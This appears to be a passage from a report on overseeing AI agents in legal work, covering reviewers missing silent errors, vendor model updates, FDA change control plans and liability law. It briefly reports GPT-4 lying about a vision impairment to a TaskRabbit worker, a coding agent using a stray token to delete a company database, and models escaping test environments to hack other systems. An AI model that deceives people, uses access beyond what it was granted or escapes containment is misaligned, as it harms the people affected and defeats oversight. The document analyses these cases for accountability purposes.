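Most of this evidence concerns decision aids, which give a person one suggestion at a time. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested people supervising a coding agent. Each of the 36 participants had the agent write six short Python functions. Two were correct, two failed a visible check, and two passed the check but contained a silent defect. The researchers had told all participants that the check covered only basic functionality.

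Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39 per cent. In 79 per cent of the tasks where they missed it, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They made some further check in 65 of the 71 tasks, so few of the failures came from not checking at all. But only 35 tasks produced evidence that could reveal the defect, and in five of those the participant did not recognise what the evidence meant.

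In one task, the agent wrote a function to total a customer's charges, and the function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily expose the mistake. A participant had to try something like a charge followed by an equal refund and notice that the balance was not zero. Participants with more programming skill found more defects, but those with more experience using agents did not.

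In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that uses a web browser. In the first of three studies, each with 12 people, participants supervised several jobs at once. When they asked the agent what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. One participant who was ordering a pizza believed an entry in the agent's log that it had put three items in the basket, although there were only two.

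The researchers then built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. Many justified a wrong verdict by saying the agent had followed a reasonable process. A lawyer who reads an agent's account of its steps and finds it sensible could make the same mistake.

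These experiments showed directly that people miss quiet mistakes in an agent's work while feeling sure of themselves. They were small, and each task was short. Dissanayake and colleagues did not limit their study to professional programmers, and the rate at which participants fixed a defect ranged from 8 to 75 per cent depending on the task. Neither study followed anyone who supervised an agent for months. We infer from research on control rooms, decision aids and colonoscopy that a lawyer's attention will decline as the agent builds up a good record, and that lawyers who stop drafting notices will become worse at judging them. The inference is fair because an agent removes more of the work that keeps a person informed than the automation in those settings does.

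The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs cannot reliably catch agents' errors, and that people therefore need to assess the work as it happens. But a person watching an agent that rarely fails has trouble staying attentive, as Bainbridge's operator does, so the proposal needs some way to direct that person's attention.

### Designs that improve checking

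One remedy is to make reviewers decide before they see the system's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance, probably because a reviewer who has formed a view has something to compare with the answer. But it takes time. Bainbridge mentions a study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help because they made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer too. An office could limit the extra work by using this method for one important step. The lawyer would read the warehouse lease and name the governing amendment, and only then see which one the agent had used.

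Explanations are less dependable. *Trusting the Tool* reports that they can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking an answer is easier than working it out. A link to the signed page of an amendment makes the agent's answer easy to check, but three paragraphs on why the agent considers the amendment valid probably do not.

Showing a system's uncertainty could direct reviewers to doubtful cases, provided that the system is uncertain where it is likely to be wrong. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* tested models on Indian law and found that their rate of high-confidence errors reached 31.7 per cent, and that they had particular trouble with recent changes to statutes. A reviewer who skipped the confident answers would have missed those errors. Before relying on a confidence score, the office should test the system on contracts whose dates are known, to check that low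 scores go with mistakes.

Planted errors may keep reviewers alert as well as test them. In the coding study, participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second. They checked about as often as before, but their checks were better targeted. Practice may explain some of the improvement, because no comparison group went without the feedback.

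Any effect of a single failure may wear off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is only weak evidence that reminders need to be frequent.

Bainbridge thought it was a mistake to make a computer fail more often to keep operators awake, because they would stop trusting it. The office can avoid most of this problem by telling reviewers that it sometimes inserts test errors and by reporting those errors separately from the agent's own mistakes.

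### When a correction makes things worse

Reviewers can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, which the arithmetic for the 1,000 contracts ignored. Suppose again that 20 dates are wrong and the reviewer corrects 16 of them. If the reviewer also wrongly changes 2 per cent of the 980 correct dates, that adds nearly 20 new errors, so the list is worse after review. At this catch rate, review helps only if the reviewer spoils fewer than about 1.6 per cent of the correct dates. If the system had got 100 dates wrong, the limit would be almost 9 per cent, so a reviewer has to be more careful about overruling a more accurate system.

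In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a randomised trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), physicians who could consult GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources did not score significantly higher for diagnostic reasoning than those who had only the usual sources. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that the model performed well by itself. The physicians may have rejected good answers, or they may not have known how to ask for them, so the trial does not prove that they failed to benefit because they overrode the model.

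Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. This result is compatible with AI helping people. In 44 randomised trials of colonoscopy that Zhou cites, doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of examinations with AI and 36.7 per cent without it. To know whether review is worthwhile, an office would need to compare the reviewed list with the agent's unreviewed list and with one a lawyer produces alone.

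### What a named reviewer proves

The experiments probably make checking look easier than it is with a good system, because their errors were more frequent. The radiologists received wrong suggestions in 12 of the 40 cases that followed the first ten, the physicians in three of six, and the programmers met a silent defect in one task out of three. The law office has errors in 2 per cent of its contracts. Attention tends to fall as failures become rarer, so a reviewer there could catch a smaller share of them. But a lawyer with a real client has stronger reasons to be careful than a volunteer in an experiment.

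Approval records alone cannot show how well a lawyer catches errors. If a lawyer approves 500 letters without a correction, the agent may have made no mistakes, or the lawyer may have missed them all. The lawyer's name on an approval shows who may be blamed for an error, but not how likely the lawyer was to find it.

Planting known errors gives the office some direct evidence of how many errors a reviewer catches, but twenty wrong dates are too few for a precise estimate. If a reviewer finds 16 of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true catch rate runs from about 56 to 94 per cent. The test errors also have to resemble real ones. A date in the wrong year is easier to spot than a correct calculation from an unsigned amendment, so a reviewer could catch most of the wrong years and still let the warehouse notice through.

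## Supervising a system that changes after approval

Testing an agent, like planting errors to test a reviewer, measures performance on the day of the test. Suppose the office tested its agent in March and let it send reminders to clients without a lawyer's approval. By September the agent may behave differently, even though nobody in the office has changed it.

### Kinds of change

Some systems learn from use, as a spam filter does when someone marks a message as junk. Most language-model products don't retrain themselves this way. If a vendor trains a model on customers' conversations, the changes arrive later, in a new version.

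An agent with fixed weights can still behave differently when the text it reads before each task changes. It might store a note that a landlord accepts notice by email, and if the note is wrong, any notice it later emails to that landlord may be invalid. People can also edit the agent's instructions, which usually include a system prompt from the vendor that the customer may never see.

The vendor can also replace the underlying model without changing the product's name or appearance. Finally, the environment can change while the system stays the same. For example, a landlord might adopt a new lease that puts the notice period in a schedule, or a new statute might lengthen the notice period.

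| Change | Does the system learn from its work? | Can the office detect the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from use | Yes | Usually only through different results |
| Stored memory | Yes, if the agent writes its own notes | Yes, if the product displays the notes |
| Edited instructions | No | Its own edits, but often not the vendor's |
| New underlying model | No | If the vendor announces it, or through testing |
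| Changed environment | No | Often, because lawyers follow the law and know their clients |

The strict definition requires an autonomous system to learn and change over time, and only learning from use and self-written memory clearly meet that requirement. The AI Act's "adaptiveness" is also about self-learning, so a supervisor needs to know that an agent without it could still write different letters next month.

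Vendors make changes that their customers can't see. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints, the access points through which other software uses a model. Before a model writes a word, it calculates a probability for each possible next word. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities for the start of the reply. These vary a little even when the model hasn't changed, so the researchers counted only shifts far outside an endpoint's usual range.

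The researchers found 37 suspected changes at seven providers, or a little under one per endpoint per year. None were at OpenAI, and 34 involved models that anyone can download and many companies host. Two providers said they could not share details, and two others did not reply. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, or show whether the answers got worse. It also needs probabilities, which only 23 per cent of the endpoints on one large marketplace supplied. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a cheap alternative that works without them, but a law firm that buys a finished product probably can't use either method itself.

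A system's instructions can also change without notice. Chauvin and colleagues cite three incidents in 2025 in which Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, ran with an altered system prompt. Grok's maker, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third.

### What a clean test supports

Suppose the office tests the agent on 300 contracts and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero, because the agent may have been lucky. If the agent gets a share p of contracts wrong, and errors are independent, the chance of n correct contracts in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the error rate at which a clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

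(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 contracts without an error, the office can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is under 1 per cent. After 50, it can say only that the rate is under about 6 per cent.

One error among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent. The rule also assumes that the person marking the test finds every error. If they catch 80 per cent of errors, a clean result supports a bound of 1.25 per cent instead of 1 per cent. And testing 300 leases from the same template is close to repeating one test 300 times, so the result provides little evidence about how the system handles supply contracts.

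The calculation also assumes a fixed error rate. The office may have good reason to expect a new version of the model to make fewer errors, since vendors try to improve their products, but the "under 1 per cent" result applies only to the version the office tested and puts no limit on the new version's error rate.

### When the vendor updates the model

An updated model can be more accurate on average and still make mistakes that the old version didn't. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared six pairs of small open models, each with an older and a newer version. The newer version was more accurate on average in every pair, by 4 to 29 percentage points, but newer versions also failed questions that their predecessors had answered correctly. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen 2.5 correctly chose the blue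 whale, but Qwen 3 chose the howler monkey. On one set of programming problems, the older models had solved between 43 and 125, and their successors failed 10 to 17 of those. Sheng and Lu looked for a warning sign, such as low confidence, that would identify these failures, but none worked best for every task and update.

Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, studied a task closer to legal work, grading how relevant a passage is to a search. They kept each set of instructions the same and changed only the model. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, exact agreement with human graders on one collection fell from 55.8 to 35.6 per cent under one set of instructions and rose from 39.0 to 45.1 per cent under another. Some of the fall may reflect stricter grading, because the scale had four grades and a near miss counted as wrong.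 But an office that has adjusted its instructions to one model can't assume they will suit the next.

New errors can also appear in work that nobody reviews. In the earlier example, a reviewer who read only the 200 contracts with amendments, which contained 16 of the 20 errors, missed 7.2 errors on average. Suppose an update fixes 18 of the 20 errors but introduces 8 new ones, all in contracts without amendments. The agent now makes 10 errors, half as many as before, but only 2 are in the contracts the reviewer reads. The reviewer catches 1.6 of the 10 on average and misses 8.4, so more errors reach clients than before the update.

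### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles updates more formally. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the agency assesses a medical device at one point in time and expects the device to stay largely the same. A manufacturer normally has to apply again before making a significant change, but with a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer can get permission for certain future changes when it first applies. Congress provided a legal basis for these plans in 2022.

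FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), which followed a December 2024 version with the same title. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer has to follow its own plan once FDA has authorised it. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises the three parts of a plan.

The *description of modifications* lists a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. It states how often they will happen, whether software will make them automatically, and whether all devices will change in the same way or each hospital's will adapt separately. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. For example, a maker of patient-monitoring software could plan to retrain its model to reduce false alarms, but it couldn't use the plan to add a new kind of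 prediction.

The *modification protocol* sets out the manufacturer's plan for the data, retraining, testing and release of each update, and specifies in advance the results each update must achieve to pass. The maker of the monitoring software would have to show that false alarms had fallen and that performance had not worsened elsewhere, for instance in detecting real emergencies. The protocol also covers how the manufacturer will inform users, monitor results and return to the old version if necessary.

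The *impact assessment* compares the benefits and risks of each change, alone and together with the others, and explains how the tests will control the risks. Two changes that are harmless alone could be harmful together, for example if one makes an alarm less sensitive and the other delays it.

If the plan covers a change and the manufacturer follows the protocol exactly, the manufacturer records the change and releases the update. If the new version misses a pass mark, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. If the manufacturer deviates from the plan, FDA can seize devices or go to court. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under such a plan to Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a scarring lung disease. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original on patients whose data wasn't used to train it. The developers also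 compared it with the old version on subgroups of patients.

Few devices have such plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found them for 43 of the 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 per cent. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that they called this a possible missed opportunity. But a manufacturer that doesn't intend to change its device doesn't need a plan. Other counts are higher. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports plans for 28 of 168 devices from 2024 alone (16.7 per cent), which is hard to reconcile with 43 over three years. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) found references to plans in 12 of 86 authorisations from the second quarter of 2026.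 The share is probably between 5 and 17 per cent.

The FDA does not rule out devices that learn continuously in use. In the December 2024 version of its guidance, the agency says it will consider plans for automatic updates and suggests that manufacturers limit how far these updates can go. In practice such devices are rare, if any exist. Healthcare Dive reported that month that the AI devices then on the US market were "locked", meaning their algorithms could not change in use. More recently, *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions* described most medical AI in use as effectively locked. China's regulator is stricter and does not allow devices to learn while in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*.

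The European Union's AI Act has a similar exception for planned changes. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, unless the provider defined the change in advance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed that definition has to be.

### What an office can do

A law office can borrow the protocol from these plans by deciding in advance how it will test an update and what counts as a pass. It can't write the description of modifications, because the vendor decides what will change.

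The action log should record which model version wrote each letter, and the office should keep dated copies of the agent's instructions and stored notes. If a client complains in November about a letter sent in June, the office can then find the other letters that version wrote.

The office also needs a fixed test set, such as 300 contracts with known dates and a few dozen situations that test the agent's conduct, such as an unsigned amendment or a client who has given no instruction. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) recommends separate pass marks for separate risks. In its example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95 per cent of tests on database code but produce no security failures. The law office could accept a few wrong dates but no notice sent without a client's instruction. Even so, passing 25 conduct tests without a failure would only be evidence that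 the error rate is under about 12 per cent, so the office should also have software that blocks such notices.

Chishti and colleagues tried their approach with 25 prompts on several Claude models. Code for one task passed every test one day and failed one the next, although the model's name had not changed. They suspect an unannounced update, but identical prompts also gave different results when they repeated them, so the failure may have been chance. An office should therefore run each conduct test several times. It should also keep some contracts in reserve, because if staff rewrite the agent's instructions until it passes all 300, that result no longer shows that its error rate on new contracts is under 1 per cent.

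The vendor contract can require notice of updates and time to test them. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends pinning, which means staying on a particular model version instead of automatically getting the latest. Pinning postpones the update until the office is ready, though vendors eventually retire old versions. The office should also run the tests on a schedule, in case the vendor changes something without notice.

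Until the new version passes, the office can narrow the agent's permissions, for example by requiring a lawyer to approve every letter, as it might have done in the agent's first week. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent whenever its vendor releases a new model version. This seems too strict for contract renewals, because notice periods keep running while the agent is off.

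A fixed test set won't reveal a changed environment. The agent could get all 300 old contracts right while misreading the landlord's new lease. The office has to add recent contracts and update the expected answers when the law changes. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, which is about hospitals, recommends reassessment at set intervals and after material changes. It also recommends that someone outside the team using the system be able to trigger a review, a sensible precaution when that team would have to do the extra work. California's guidance for lawyers also calls for periodic reassessment.

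### Whether retesting costs too much

If every update requires new tests, checking could use up the time the agent saves. Yu and colleagues concede that repeated validation is costly and undermines one of the main attractions of using a model as a judge.

Testing the agent on renewal dates takes a modest amount of staff time. At three minutes a contract, preparing 300 correct answers takes 15 hours, but the office does most of that work only once. After an update, a program can compare the agent's dates with the correct ones, so a person needs to read only the mismatches. Twenty mismatches would take an hour, which adds up to 12 hours a year if the agent is updated every month. One full review of 1,000 contracts would take 50 hours. An office that handles only forty contracts a year may still be better off without a test set, because a lawyer can read them all in two hours.

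The objection is stronger for an agent's choice of steps. Testing those choices requires a simulated mailbox, clients who reply in different ways, and a person to judge what the agent did. No test set can cover everything the agent might do. The FDA has a similar problem with medical devices that use generative AI. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the agency thinks these devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs for the usual testing on a representative sample.

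An office can save effort by matching the test to what the agent is allowed to do. If the agent only sets reminders, a quick run on fifty contracts may be enough after a minor update, but an agent that sends formal notices by itself would need the full set and the conduct tests every time. For notices like the one for the warehouse, keeping the lawyer's approval permanently may take less work than showing after every update that the agent can do without it.

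## Who answers for the work

Even if a lawyer approves every formal notice, some bad ones will go out. Suppose an AI agent finds an unsigned amendment to a warehouse lease, treats it as binding and concludes that the landlord must receive notice by 30 September instead of 30 June. In August the lawyer approves the notice without opening the amendment. By then the lease has already renewed, and the client owes £60,000 in rent for another year in a building it no longer wants.

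A client who asks who is responsible could mean any of three things. Moral responsibility is about who deserves blame. Professional accountability means having to explain the work to the client or a professional body, and accepting discipline if the work fell short. Legal liability, in a case like this, means having to pay for the loss. If the landlord accepts the late notice, the lawyer may still have to answer to a professional body even though nobody has lost any money. If a paralegal makes a careless mistake, the firm may have to pay even though its partners did nothing wrong.

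### One late notice

The lawyer who approved the notice is the first person the client will ask about it. The firm employs the lawyer, took the client's fee, and decided how many notices the lawyer had to approve that afternoon.

The deployer is whoever puts the agent to work, gives it access to files and decides which steps need approval. Here that is the firm. If a firm hired an outside company to run the agent, the two might disagree about who should have required a check for signatures.

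Often one company sells the agent and another trained the model inside it, so there may be two developers who explain the mistake differently. The seller's instructions may not have distinguished signed documents from unsigned ones, or the model may have failed to follow instructions that did.

The insurer had no part in the mistake. It pays because the firm bought a policy, and only if that policy covers work done with an agent. The payment can compensate the client without settling who was to blame.

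The date-extraction program copied 30 September from the same amendment because it has a rule that takes the latest date in the folder. If the firm had used that program instead of the agent, the loss and the list of people who might answer for it would be the same, but the error would be much easier to explain. Anyone who can read the code can find the rule, and a test on known contracts could have exposed it. In the agent's case, nobody wrote a rule to rely on unsigned amendments, and the agent might get the date right if the office ran it again, so the client, the firm and the developers would have to argue from the log about what happened and who should have prevented it.

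### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that nobody can justly answer for what some machines do. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, quotes his description of a "responsibility gap", a situation in which "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to assume responsibility for them. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it.
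2. Nobody has enough control over what a learning machine does.
3. So nobody is responsible for what a learning machine does.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The first premise is plausible because we don't usually blame people for things they could neither predict nor prevent. The second depends on how machines learn. Part of a learning machine's behaviour comes from data or experience, so its programmers did not choose all of it, and its users chose even less.

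The second premise can also hold for an agent that has fixed weights and no memory, and so learns nothing from its work. Nobody decided that it should rely on the unsigned amendment. If there is a gap, it exists wherever a system makes choices that no person has made or approved.

Philosophers disagree about whether the gap is real. According to Calderonio, Robert Sparrow believes it is, Sven Nyholm believes it is real but can be closed, and Daniel Tigard and Peter Königs reject it.

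One reply is that people control the decision to deploy an agent. The firm could decide whether to use one, on which contracts and with what checks, even though it could not control how the agent read this amendment. It also did not need to predict this particular mistake, because anyone who uses an agent on 1,000 contracts can predict that it will misread a few.

This reply works well against a firm that bought an agent and never tested it, but less well against a careful firm. Suppose the firm had tested the agent thoroughly, the lawyer had opened the amendment, and someone at the landlord's office had forged the client's signature on it. Blaming the firm merely for using an agent would be harsh, especially if its paralegals used to miss more deadlines than the agent does. Perhaps nobody at the firm deserves blame. But accidents like this also happen with ordinary tools and human staff,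 so they don't reveal a special problem with autonomous systems. The firm may still owe the client an explanation and possibly money.

### The start button

Calderonio defends a stronger claim. He imagines a factory that builds cars without human help once someone presses a start button. One day a part is missing, so the robots change the design and make a substitute from other parts. Calderonio concedes that it may be too much to hold the person who pressed the button entirely responsible for a result they could not foresee. But he concludes that they assume full responsibility for the output by pressing it, because nothing would have happened without that decision and they knew that the robots might adapt in unexpected ways.

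On this view the factory does not really act, because it cannot refuse to start, whereas a person whose alarm clock rings can stay in bed. Calderonio argues that even if a programmer added a line of code that let the factory refuse orders at random, it would still be carrying out the programmer's decision. One objection compares AI systems to children, whose parents stop answering for them once they grow up. He replies that children eventually escape their parents' control, but an AI system needs an input every time it runs.

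He also rejects the idea that a user delegates work to an AI system the way a manager delegates it to an employee. An employee becomes responsible for a task by accepting it, and a program can't accept anything.

These are good reasons to think that responsibility does not pass to the machine, but they don't show that it belongs to whoever pressed the button. In the law office, a paralegal might start the batch because a partner told them to, or an incoming email might start the agent overnight. The notice also would not have gone wrong if the partner had not chosen the agent or the administrator had not given it a mailbox. But the same is true of the landlord who signed the lease, and nobody would blame the landlord, so being necessary to an outcome is not enough for blame. Calderonio leaves open how to judge harm that appears months later, as harm from a missed renewal often does.

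The reply from professional duty is that a lawyer who accepts a client's instructions promises that the work will receive proper care, whoever or whatever does it. Under the professional rules for lawyers, a lawyer can delegate the search for amendments but not responsibility for keeping that promise. Because the lawyer made the promise in advance, it holds even if they don't control each step. This largely closes the gap in professional accountability. It does not prove that the lawyer deserves moral blame, so Matthias may still be right about blame in the hardest cases.

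### The moral crumple zone

People can also blame someone who had very little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

The Uber crash is an example of this, though not a pure one. Chesterman (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, explains that the car's software determined 1.3 seconds before the impact that it needed to brake hard. Uber had disabled emergency braking to avoid erratic driving, and the system had no way to alert Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver. Police concluded that she had most likely been streaming a television show. Prosecutors charged her but not Uber, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment.

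Vasquez was partly to blame, because she could have watched the road. But Uber gave her a monotonous task, no alarm and a car that would not brake in an emergency, which made a lapse of attention more likely and more dangerous. Chesterman remarks that a backup driver satisfies the "legal fiction" that the car has a driver, although such a driver, like Bainbridge's operators, is unlikely to stay attentive for long.

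The replies to Matthias can create a crumple zone if people apply them carelessly. Someone could use the start-button argument to blame whoever clicked "run", or the argument from professional duty to blame whoever signed. The lawyer signed the warehouse notice, but if the firm expected two hundred approvals an hour, it made careful reading impossible. Before blaming the lawyer, we should ask whether they had time to open the amendment, could see that the agent had relied on it, and were free to hold the notice back. Even under those conditions, careful reviewers miss some errors.

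In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue that explaining a failure by calling the system "autonomous" draws attention away from the people who set its permissions, designed its training and approved its use. One of Calderonio's examples illustrates this. In a test before GPT-4's release, the model persuaded a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs, to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. It pretended to have a vision impairment. The testers had suggested using the worker, and they prompted the model to reason when the worker asked whether it was a robot. Their part is easily lost when the story is retold as a machine deciding to lie.

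Medsker and Virmani also write that when an agent fails, the failure is "everyone's and no one's", because no single person controls all the causes. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, describes such a failure at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026, a coding agent there had a problem with its login details. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's main database. Somebody had left the token in that file, and somebody had allowed software holding it to delete data. Medsker and Virmani are right that nobody controlled all of this, but having many contributors does not make a failure "no one's", and courts have long dealt with losses that have several causes.

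### Negligence

The most familiar legal route is negligence. *AB 316*, the California Legislature's analysis of a bill on AI and liability, explains that a claimant in that state must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the loss, both in fact and closely enough for the law to count it. Developers and users of AI can be liable if their oversight or deployment falls below a reasonable standard of care.

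The firm could have been careless in choosing the agent, for instance by skipping the tests, or in supervising it. The client has to show that people were careless, so it doesn't matter whether software can be careless.

Proving that carelessness caused the loss may be harder. In civil cases, claimants usually have to show that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the loss. Suppose reasonable care required a lawyer to compare every notice with the signed documents, and lawyers who do so catch 80 per cent of errors. If the firm skipped that check, the client has a good case. But if reasonable care required only a review of a random tenth of the contracts, the chance that it would have caught this error is 0.1 × 0.8, or 8 per cent. A firm that reviewed nothing was still careless, but its carelessness probably didn't cause this loss.

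The client could argue that the sample would have revealed other mistakes and led the firm to stop using the system. That argument is stronger if the firm used the date-extraction program rather than the agent, because the program's errors are more likely to share a cause.

Negligence also doesn't cover every loss. If the firm took reasonable care, it was not negligent, and the client has to find another claim or bear the loss. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm other people.

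Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may see an AI system's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. This is one consultant's prediction, but it gives careful firms a good reason to keep records of their tests and limits.

### How far software resembles an employee

Employers usually answer for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employers were careful. If a paralegal had negligently relied on the unsigned amendment, the client would not need to show that the firm had trained or supervised the paralegal badly. The client would benefit if the same rule applied to the agent.

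The analogy is imperfect, because this rule makes an employer pay for somebody else's wrong, and software is not a legal person and cannot owe the client a duty of care. A court could get around this by asking whether the agent's act would have been negligent if a paralegal had done it. That seems fair, since a firm should not owe its clients less because it has replaced a paralegal with an agent. But this test will be hard to apply to mistakes that no paralegal would make.

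Another part of the analogy would favour the firm. Employers can escape liability when employees act for their own purposes. If courts applied that exception to software, a firm could avoid liability for an agent that invented a false identity to obtain a document, which is the sort of conduct other people most need protection from.

Some decisions have treated what an AI system tells people as the company's own statement. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) describes a Canadian case in which an Air Canada chatbot told Jake Moffatt in 2022 that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected that argument and ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02. It held that the airline was responsible for all the information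 on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected its defence that users could check the answers themselves. The ruling is relevant to the law firm too, which could hardly argue that its client should have checked the deadline. But both cases concern what an AI system told people, not steps an agent took.

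A 2026 decision in the United States did concern an agent's acts. Amazon had obtained a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an AI company whose agent shops on Amazon for its users. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the injunction on 4 August. The court thought Amazon unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its servers in breach of computer hacking laws. According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, the court considered that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September.

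By the same reasoning, the law firm would be the one that accessed a landlord's online portal when its agent logged in. But the ruling was preliminary and concerned access to computers, not who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing.

The law is least settled when an AI system does something nobody ordered. In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Stan (2026) wrote in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that nobody was quite sure of the answer. The doubt is about which people or companies should be held responsible. According to Brinsa, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, has refused to treat AI agents as independent actors.

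### California's AB 316

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". This rule is in Civil Code section 1714.46, added by AB 316. The governor signed the bill in October 2025, and the law firm Baker Botts notes that it took effect on 1 January 2026. If the warehouse case arose in California, the rule would bind the firm, any outside company that ran the agent for it, and the developers.

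Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) calls the law "a simple but powerful guardrail", though its power is less obvious than its simplicity. Defendants can still present any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and can show that someone else was partly at fault. Claimants still have to prove every element of their case, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee points out. The committee also knew of no defendant who had won with the argument that the law now prohibits.

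Business groups opposed California's AB 316 because they feared it would exclude relevant evidence about how an AI system behaved. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) records that an amendment on 2 September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remain available.

The firm could not defend itself by saying that the agent had misread the amendment on its own, but it could argue that no reasonable check would have exposed a forged signature. Cases between these two are harder. The law allows the firm to argue that it could not have foreseen what the agent did, but this comes close to saying that the agent acted autonomously, which is not a defense. Courts will have to decide how far a foreseeability argument can rely on the agent's autonomy.

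The Rules Committee's analysis also repeats a warning that the law may encourage more lawsuits and raise insurance costs for public bodies. This could happen even if nobody had ever won with the old defence, because claimants who feared it might work may have settled for less or not sued at all.

The law makes little difference to the date-extraction program, which probably falls outside both the law's definition of AI and the AI Act's. Even if it were covered, its seller could hardly claim that the program had acted autonomously.

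### The revised Product Liability Directive

In Europe, someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving carelessness. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) updates the 1985 rules and covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the old rules. Member States have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

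The new rules treat software as a product, even when customers use it over the internet, and treat an AI provider as its manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) emphasises that a company that sells an agent under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer. Such a company cannot use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person. If the seller of the agent and the developer of its model are both liable, the claimant can recover the full amount from either. This shared liability removes much of the difficulty that Medsker and Virmani see in failures with many causes.

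The claimant has to prove the damage, a defect and the link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. If the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court requires it, the court presumes a defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can then try to prove otherwise. According to the recitals of the EU Directive, claimants don't have to explain an AI system's specific characteristics to get this help.

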